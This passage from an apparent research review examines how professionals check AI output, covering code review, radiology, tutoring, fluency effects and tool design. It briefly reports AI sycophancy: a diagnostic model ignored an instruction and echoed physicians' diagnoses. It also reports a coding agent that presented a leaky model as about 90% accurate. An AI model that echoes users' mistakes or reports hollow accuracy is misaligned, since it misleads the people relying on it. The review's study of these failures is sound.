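Other projects may differ. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in open-source projects, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human-authored rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had instructed the agent. The comparable figure for human-authored pull requests was 21.5%.

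### Are reversions a good measure of quality?

Reversions, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. One might expect them to rise if developers were letting more bad code through. Pull request authors were also not significantly more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

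This is somewhat reassuring, but reversions are a weak measure of quality. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it, and programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reversions rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reversions per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold.

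Bug fixes rose faster, by 2.6-fold per developer. Some may have repaired faults in new AI code, but AI also makes it easier to fix old bugs that nobody had time for, and the researchers had no records that distinguished the two. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but caution that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. For instance, code that accepts any security certificate could run for years before anyone had a reason to revert it.

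## Does expertise protect against accepting wrong answers?

Experts catch more of an AI's mistakes than people who know less about the subject, as the most experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, but they still miss many. Some experts also reject correct advice that would have improved their work. The same person can make both mistakes, because someone can be confident enough to reject a suggestion without having the knowledge or time to find an error.

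### A worthless model that looked accurate

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to do the task, which came from a real hiring test that gave job applicants several days but no AI.

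Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data about how employees work. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Participants therefore had to invent a stand-in for leaving, known as a proxy label.

Suppose the agent labels everyone who attends few meetings and sends few emails as having left, then trains a model to predict that label from data that includes the number of meetings and emails. The model scores very well because it only has to reproduce the agent's rule, but the score doesn't measure how well it predicts who really leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the instructions without further guidance, it made this mistake and reported an accuracy of about 90%.

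Participants submitted 20 notebooks, documents that combine code, results and explanation. Five had no trained model, so they could not contain the flaw. Eleven of the other 15 did, and none of the participants who submitted those 11 noticed it.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' self-rated data-science experience and confidence. The averages below leave out participants who produced too little to mark.

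| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Trained a model that contained the flaw | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Average score for the soundness of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |

Experts completed less of the task but understood more of it. Four of them explored the data first, steered the analysis by hand and questioned the agent's output. They completed 16% of what the task required on average, compared with 79% for the nine participants who reviewed the output superficially. The four experts might have finished if they'd had several days instead of 30 minutes.

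Only two of the 20 participants showed that they had noticed the leakage or deliberately avoided it, and both were among the eight expert data scientists. This fits the idea that expertise helps, but the numbers are very small. If noticing had nothing to do with expertise, both would still be experts about 15% of the time (8/20 × 7/19).

Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the work to three subagents, ignored the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. His expertise could not protect him from accepting wrong answers because he never used it to check the output.

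Participants who were more willing beforehand to trust an AI with data science were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not significantly sounder or more complete. Experts tended to trust the AI more than novices did, and only one of the eight experts had low trust.

The participants also reviewed a flawed notebook without AI help. Most of the errors stated openly in its text were caught by more than half of them. But nobody noticed that the notebook reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. To catch this, they would have had to compare the explanation with the number. Both experts and novices seem to find this kind of checking difficult, with or without AI.

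### Tutors who overruled correct advice

In some studies, experts lose more than they gain by resisting an AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Their guidelines described good praise as specific and recognising effort instead of ability. Participants judged some examples alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time.

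The table shows the share of questions participants answered wrongly. The figures with AI are averages across the experiment's four AI conditions, which differed in how the AI explained its verdict.

| | Tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict wrong: errors without seeing it | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict wrong: errors after seeing it (over-reliance) | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| AI verdict right: errors without seeing it | 25.1% | 22.3% |
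| AI verdict right: errors after seeing it (under-reliance) | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The AI influenced the tutors less than it influenced the other participants, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, their resistance caused more errors than it prevented. With AI, the tutors answered 71.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% for the others.

The tutors' resistance to the AI would have been an advantage if the AI had been less accurate. If *p* is the share of verdicts that are right, tutors answer 0.819*p* + 0.304(1 − *p*) of the questions correctly and the others answer 0.892*p* + 0.204(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.58, and below that the tutors would do better, assuming that neither group changed how readily it followed the AI. An expert who formed the habit of overruling a poor tool may therefore need to drop it when the tool improves.

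These tutors had limited expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better at the task than the other participants (69.6% correct against 71.4%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. If so, they had the confidence of experts but no more skill than the other participants, and a veteran teacher might overrule the AI more successfully.

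### Radiologists who gave a better AI too little weight

Radiologists have much more training, but they also fail to make good use of AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

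To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own reading. Their best-fitting model amounts to this:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26

Here, "AI evidence" means how many times more likely the AI's estimate is if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. Someone who correctly combined this evidence with their own reading would give each an exponent of 1 and count only what the AI added to that reading.

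Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by 9, to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the odds rise only to about 0.52, or 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

The radiologists did worse with AI when its estimate was uncertain. Underweighting alone would not cause this, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, only less far than they should. The researchers attribute the harm to a second mistake, which was treating the AI's estimate as an independent opinion. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so a faint shadow that raises one's estimate will often raise the other's too, and the radiologists counted it twice. Because of the two mistakes, they made too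 little use of strong AI evidence and were misled by weak evidence.

Whether experts give AI advice too little weight (automation neglect) or too much (automation bias) may depend on the kind of advice. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw a probability with no argument to support it. In Qazi's trial, physicians trained in AI received advice as text from an LLM, and wrong advice lowered their scores.

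Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed data on the same 227 radiologists to see who gained most from AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more because they had more mistakes to correct. But among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. A match one standard deviation closer went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, which is small but nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points in this analysis. Knowing how often they are wrong therefore seems to help radiologists independently of how accurate they are, though the analysis cannot show that training them to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain.

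High skill may also protect what experts contribute beyond the AI's advice. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists gained less from a patient's clinical history when they also had AI advice. Some reduction is reasonable because the AI makes the image more informative, but the reduction was about 2.6 times as large as the researchers could justify. It appeared in all groups except the most skilled.

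Radiologists also overrule AI in everyday practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They agreed with 97% of the AI's negative readings but only 84% of its positive ones. Some of the positive readings they rejected must have been false alarms, so these figures do not show how often they overruled the AI when it was right.

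Experts seem to do best when they know something specific about the point in dispute. Ma's two data scientists knew to ask how the label related to the information the model used. Catching the weather-station error also depended more on knowing about the station than on programming skill. When experts have no such knowledge, disagreeing with an AI that is usually right will mostly make them less accurate.

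### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Confidence also affects whether people try to check. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Most meant something close to checking by critical thinking, such as comparing an answer with other sources or making sure it met a client's requirements.

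People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, which would take someone from a 60% chance of reporting it to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output raised them by about 36%. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these task-specific ratings.

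This evidence is about confidence rather than skill. Nobody marked the respondents' work, so those who reported more critical thinking may not have caught more errors. Confident people may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. In O'Brien's survey of scientists who program, confidence in evaluating AI output was almost uncorrelated with the number of checks they described. Confidence may also have led Chen's tutors to reject good answers.

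### Work just outside one's field

Knowledge of the subject did not prevent mistakes in the best-known early experiment on professionals using LLMs. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to the summary in *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality on 18 tasks that suited the AI, such as generating ideas and persuasive writing. GPT-4 tended to give wrong answers on another task, which involved combining interviews with spreadsheet data to analyse a business. On that task, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among consultants with AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*.

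The difficult task was beyond GPT-4 but was ordinary work for a consultant. Current models might well solve it, so the 19-point figure is mainly of historical interest. However, Ma's experiment found a similar problem with a 2026 model, which shows that people can still accept a plausible but wrong answer on a task the AI handles badly.

The risk is probably greater when the professional is also unfamiliar with the task. Suppose a contracts lawyer drafts a settlement with an injured employee and asks an AI for the paragraph on tax. Her licence allows her to sign the whole agreement. She can see that the paragraph is clear and confirm that the statute it cites exists. A US tax lawyer would first ask how much of the payment is for physical injury and how much is for lost wages under a separate claim, because the tax treatment may differ. The contracts lawyer may not know to ask this, and she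 won't learn from the paragraph that she should.

A lawyer who doesn't practise tax law may still feel able to judge an AI's answer to a tax question, because the vocabulary and kinds of source are familiar. In a field she knew nothing about, such as structural engineering, she would probably call a specialist. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, use the term "professional domain drift" for people's reliance on AI reasoning in neighbouring fields that they cannot reliably evaluate. They propose that an AI should give more warnings in a user's weaker fields. They tested whether LLMs would follow such a scheme but did not test it on people, so the idea that neighbouring fields are especially risky remains a plausible hypothesis.

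AI makes it more attractive to give people work outside their own field. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a British company in which three groups of employees tried to produce the kind of article that the company's web analysts regularly wrote for its site. The groups were the web analysts themselves, marketing specialists who did not usually write these articles, and data scientists and software developers (Fortune, 2026). AI closed more of the gap with the web analysts for the marketing specialists, whose occupation was closer to theirs, than for the data scientists and developers. It also helped more with planning an article than with writing it. The experiment compared speed and quality and did not test whether people could spot the AI's mistakes. But if people in neighbouring fields can produce respectable work with AI,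 managers have a reason to give them more of it.

Four of the five software engineers in Ma's study counted as novices at data science. One had AI agents critique each other's work and submitted a complete notebook without catching the leakage. The critique looked like a review, but she did not know enough to tell whether it had covered the important question.

Novices also overestimated how closely they would supervise the agent. Ma and colleagues found that novices were an average of 1.08 points less involved on a five-point scale than they had said they would be, while experts' estimates were about right on average. The comparison is imperfect because participants were describing their usual work. Novices may be more involved there because they know more about that work than about the study's task.

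In Lee's survey, 58 of the 319 respondents mentioned barriers to inspecting AI answers, including not knowing enough about the subject. To measure how often other people fail to recognise that they know too little, researchers could give tax lawyers and contracts lawyers the same AI-drafted paragraph with a planted error, then record who finds the error, who asks for help and who signs off on the paragraph.

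### Does using AI erode the skill of checking?

Even experts might become worse at checking if they use AI for long enough. The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied procedures done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

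A fall that large would matter to patients, but the study does not establish that AI caused it, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients in the later period may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. A few months of data are also too little to tell whether the doctors had a lasting loss of skill or a habit of waiting for the AI's highlights that they might drop after a week without them.

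The study measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they check an AI. The two skills are closely related for omission errors, since a doctor who would not find a growth alone is unlikely to notice that the AI missed it. They may be less closely related for commission errors, since a doctor might lose the habit of searching the whole bowel and still be good at dismissing false alarms.

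Lee and colleagues cite an older argument for expecting some loss of skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the exceptions, so they lose the practice they need to handle them. Lee and colleagues add that someone who thinks critically only when the stakes are high may be out of practice when it matters. They surveyed people about single tasks and did not follow anyone over time, so they could not test this.

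Beginners may never acquire the skill. One designer in Ma's study spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions about the method, but could not recall the details afterwards. The session lasted only half an hour, which is too short to learn much by any method. Over a year, a beginner who keeps asking such questions might learn a great deal, but one who accepts finished notebooks probably won't learn how to spot label leakage.

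A better study would randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups on unaided work and on AI output with planted errors. If the AI group did worse only on unaided work, its members would have lost a skill they may rarely need while the AI is available. If they also missed more planted errors, using AI would have weakened the human check meant to catch its mistakes.

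## Why does fluent, finished-looking output get less scrutiny?

Professionals who can't check everything decide what to check partly by how finished the work seems. This works fairly well for human work, because people who write carelessly often research carelessly too, but poorly for AI output, since an LLM's wrong answers can be as polished as its right ones. Experiments show that longer answers make people more confident, and that explanations and code comments make them more willing to accept AI output. However, few of these experiments measured whether people also checked less, and most participants were not experts.

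### How polish works as a shortcut

A law partner who has read hundreds of associates' memos learns that muddled writing tends to come with muddled research. Judging the writing takes a minute and checking the research takes hours, so the partner starts using the writing to decide how closely to check each memo. An AI's memo is clearly written whether or not its research is sound, so the partner reads it quickly even when the research is bad.

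In a made-up example, a junior lawyer and an AI each write 100 memos. Each writer has 20 memos with a serious mistake, and the partner closely checks only the memos that look rough.

| | Junior | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 72 | 76 |
| Sound but rough | 8 | 4 |
| Mistaken but polished | 4 | 19 |
| Mistaken and rough | 16 | 1 |

By checking only the memos that look unpolished, the partner reads 24 of the junior's 100 memos and can catch 16 of the 20 mistakes. The AI also makes 20 mistakes in 100 memos, but only five look unpolished, so the partner can catch just one mistake. A polished memo has about a 5% chance of containing a mistake if the junior wrote it (4 of 76) and a 20% chance if the AI did (19 of 95), because the AI's memos are equally likely to look polished whether or not they contain mistakes. If the AI made only four mistakes in 100 memos, the partner would miss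 about as many as with the junior.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without LLM help, but a lower chance for LLM-assisted papers. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They estimated from the wording of the abstracts which papers had LLM help, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

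The study does not establish that LLMs caused the reversal, because researchers who use them may differ from those who don't. It also looked at complex writing, which is not quite the same as polished writing. Still, it gives some reason for optimism about experts. Its measures of quality came from peer review, and reviewers judged LLM-assisted papers with elaborate prose more harshly, so they were not simply misled by the prose.

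### What psychologists know about fluency

People may also respond to polish without thinking about it. Psychologists call how easily something is read and understood its fluency, and have found that people tend to take fluency as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow type on a white background. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones, which were harder to read, at about the chance rate.

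Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer. Many psychologists attribute this to fluency, because a familiar statement is easier to process. *Illusory implications* describes a rival explanation from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people believe any idea by default and need effort to reject it. If Gilbert is right, a busy reviewer might believe a clumsily worded error almost as readily as a polished one.

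Reber and Schwarz's participants had little to judge the statements by except how they looked. A lawyer can open the cited case, so the experiment is more relevant to whether a lawyer feels any doubt than to what happens once they start checking.

Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues claimed in 2007 that people think more carefully when text is hard to read. They gave 40 students three trick maths problems in either a clear font or a barely legible one. Of the students given the clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those given the poor font. This would suggest that people check an ugly draft better than a tidy one.

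Later studies did not support the claim. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy-to-read fonts and 1.42 with hard-to-read ones, according to The Learning Scientists (2016). A large replication project also repeated the 2007 team's experiment on logic puzzles and found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*.

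Other results are mixed. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes a study that asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark. When the font was hard to read, people more often noticed that it should have been Noah. But the paper also describes a study in which a clear infographic helped people identify false health news. *Demotivated, but still attentive* found that an awkward font did not improve reading comprehension and made readers less motivated. Making AI drafts harder to read is therefore unlikely to make professionals check them better, and clear writing may make some errors easier to spot.

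### Do people question finished work less?

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude, which Anthropic makes, from one week in January 2026. "Fluency" in the title means skill at using AI. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

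These gaps are small, with the largest amounting to about 63 of the 1,209 conversations. They are still a little surprising, because users revised artifacts more than other output, and conversations with more revision generally contain more questioning.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but also gives two other explanations. Many artifacts, such as a web page design, may need less fact-checking than a legal analysis. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, for instance by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague.

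Checks outside the chat could matter a lot, since the scientists in O'Brien's survey mentioned running code far more often than asking the AI to explain it. The Index would count a scientist who asked Claude for its reasons and believed them, but not one who ran a program on data with a known answer. It also covered a general sample of users rather than professionals reviewing work they had to sign.

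Researchers could test this directly by giving professionals the same content, with the same errors, as either rough notes or a finished document, and recording what they check.

### Longer answers make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of an LLM's answers and asked 179 people in the US to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a phrase about how sure the model was.

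People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person gave a random right answer a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one was about the same with long explanations (0.54) as with none (0.57), where guessing would score 0.5. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained information about which answers were right that the explanations did not convey.

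In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could see the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Most of Steyvers's participants did not know the subjects, and the models were older. A tax lawyer would have more chances to find a mistake in a long paragraph on tax than in a one-line answer. A contracts lawyer who uses that paragraph for a settlement is more like the participants, reassured by the extra detail but unable to judge it.

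### What explanations and sources do

A feature that helps people judge answers should make them accept more right ones, fewer wrong ones, or both, while a feature that only persuades will make them accept more answers whether right or wrong.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in which 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers included an explanation and whether they included links to sources.

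*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. High school graduates, 25 per group, judged an AI's answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a reasoning trace, the text a model generates before giving its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
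|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
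| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Kim's experiment, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Participants accepted many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Sources helped even though most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. This difference may exist because more careful people clicked more often. Participants who opened a source still accepted most of Theta's wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

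Explanations sometimes helped people notice mistakes. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences between the questions may account for the gap. People still accepted most of the contradictory answers, much as Ma's participants missed a mismatch between a number and its explanation. As models improve, they will probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers will have this clue less often.

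Persuasive explanations also do less harm when the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 77% of questions correctly with explanations and sources (0.95 × 79.9% + 0.05 × 23.1%) and about 71% with sources alone.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't fully support this. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6. Reasoning traces left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

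People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference from the answer-only group runs from 21 percentage points fewer to 7 more.

Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

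### Comments in code

Programmers use comments to explain what code does, and AI assistants readily add them. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 people who could program in JavaScript first tried to solve a problem alone. They then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how similar each person's final code was to ChatGPT's.

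Participants used more of the AI's code when it had comments (p = 0.027), measured by how similar their code was to the AI's, excluding the comments. More experienced programmers responded to comments about as much as less experienced ones, though few participants were experts, since half had programmed for three years or less. Participants' attitudes to AI did not predict how much of its code they used.

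All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so it was sensible to use more of them, and the experiment measured adoption rather than over-reliance. Comments may have helped people understand the code well enough to use it, but they may also have made it look better than it was. Li and colleagues cite research by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable even when the comments were poor.

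### What makes an answer easier to check

Some features of AI output make it easier to check by pointing the reader to something independent of the AI. For instance, a page number in a citation lets a lawyer open the decision and look for the quotation. Two more paragraphs on why the case supports the client may make the brief feel complete, but they come from the same AI as the citation, so the lawyer can't use them to confirm it.

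Code comments can discourage checking or help with it. The weather-station function from earlier treated only empty values as missing, but the station recorded gaps as −999. The comment "ignores missing readings" would make that function look careful, while "assumes missing readings are empty" would give the programmer a specific claim to compare with the station's manual. The two comments are equally polished, and the second helps only if the programmer looks at the manual.

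Features that help people check an AI's answer can also reassure people who don't check it. Some of Kim's participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment, found that people who saw retrieved evidence were more confident than those who saw only an AI's explanation, including when their judgements were wrong.

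### Can reviewers learn to ignore polish?

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short-term jobs, seem to have quickly learned to rely less on tailored cover letters once AI could write them. In April 2023, the site gave some workers an AI tool that wrote a cover letter to fit each job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after. Before the tool arrived, a tailored letter made a callback more likely. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%.

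The fall began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. Employers instead paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. They could not see who had used the tool, so tailored letters that workers wrote without it also lost much of their value.

Professionals reviewing AI drafts may find this harder to learn. The average job on the site attracted about 51 applications, so employers could compare many newly polished letters. A doctor or lawyer usually sees one draft at a time and may never find out about the errors they missed. Employers could also rely on a worker's reputation, while an AI tool's record becomes less informative with each new version.

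## How do the layout and framing of a tool change what gets checked?

Designers of an AI tool decide when to show its answer, how much of its working to show, what to call the tool and what happens when a user does nothing. Of these choices, what the tool displays has the clearest effect on whether people catch its mistakes. In a large experiment at Google DeepMind, showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Doctors' overall scores differed little whether they saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Managers were about equally good at finding errors in a document whether they thought an AI tool or a new employee had drafted it.

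The doctors and managers were professionals doing familiar kinds of work. Most of the evidence on what to display comes from members of the public recruited and paid online, so it is a weaker guide to experts.

### Showing the AI's answer first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their answers first, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

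| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to patients.

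One possible reason is that physicians who had already committed to an answer were reluctant to change it. Another is that the AI had less to add, because it tended to repeat what the physician had written. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, quotes the researchers' instruction to the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the AI does not seem to have followed it. The researchers compared its output in 58 cases with the three diagnoses that physicians in the AI-second group had first written down. The AI listed all three in 48% of cases when it had seen those answers, and in 3% when it had not.

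An AI that repeats a clinician's wrong diagnosis can seem to confirm it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a loop in which a clinician's mistaken assumption shapes the model's answer, which then reassures the clinician. The paper suggests recording both judgements before sharing either, though this still needs testing. Software could keep the judgements separate by saving the clinician's answer and sending the AI only the case.

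Everett and colleagues also suspect, but did not measure, that physicians who see the AI's answer first anchor on it, adjusting too little from that answer. They planted no errors, so we cannot tell from the trial which order leads physicians to accept more wrong answers. The AI was usually right, so following it mostly raised scores. In the AI-second group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians read the AI's view and fell in 12.

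### Making users answer first

Asking physicians to answer before they see the AI's view is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. Medicine used the idea before AI, for example in checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whose participants were online workers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one of its designs, in which people had to make their own prediction before they could see the AI's. Such forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

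Some professionals already form their own answer before consulting the AI, even when the tool doesn't force them to. Several radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they read the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the image to examine any differences. One compared it to "playing a spot-the-difference game". These are the radiologists' own accounts of good practice, and a radiologist with a long queue may not always follow it.

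Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This is a serious limitation, because those people may be the most likely to accept an AI's answer unchecked. If a design requires users to enter their own answer, a hurried user can still type a guess and then adopt the AI's.

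Forcing also takes time. Physicians in Everett's study spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure widened the gap to 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour to a day with 20 such cases.

A forcing design may also lead people to reject more good advice. The expert in this report's first table accepted 12 of 20 wrong answers and rejected 4 of 80 right ones. Suppose a forcing design reduced the accepted errors to 8 but doubled the rejected right answers to 8. The expert would still misjudge 16 answers in 100. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the expert's error rates with and without the design were unchanged, the design would prevent one accepted error in every 100 answers and add about five wrong rejections. That could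 still be worthwhile for a lawyer, who may lose only a few minutes by rejecting a sound citation, but a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may treat the patient for the wrong disease.

### Verdicts, evidence and opposed answers

Designers can also leave out the AI's conclusion. In the Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 70 people. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

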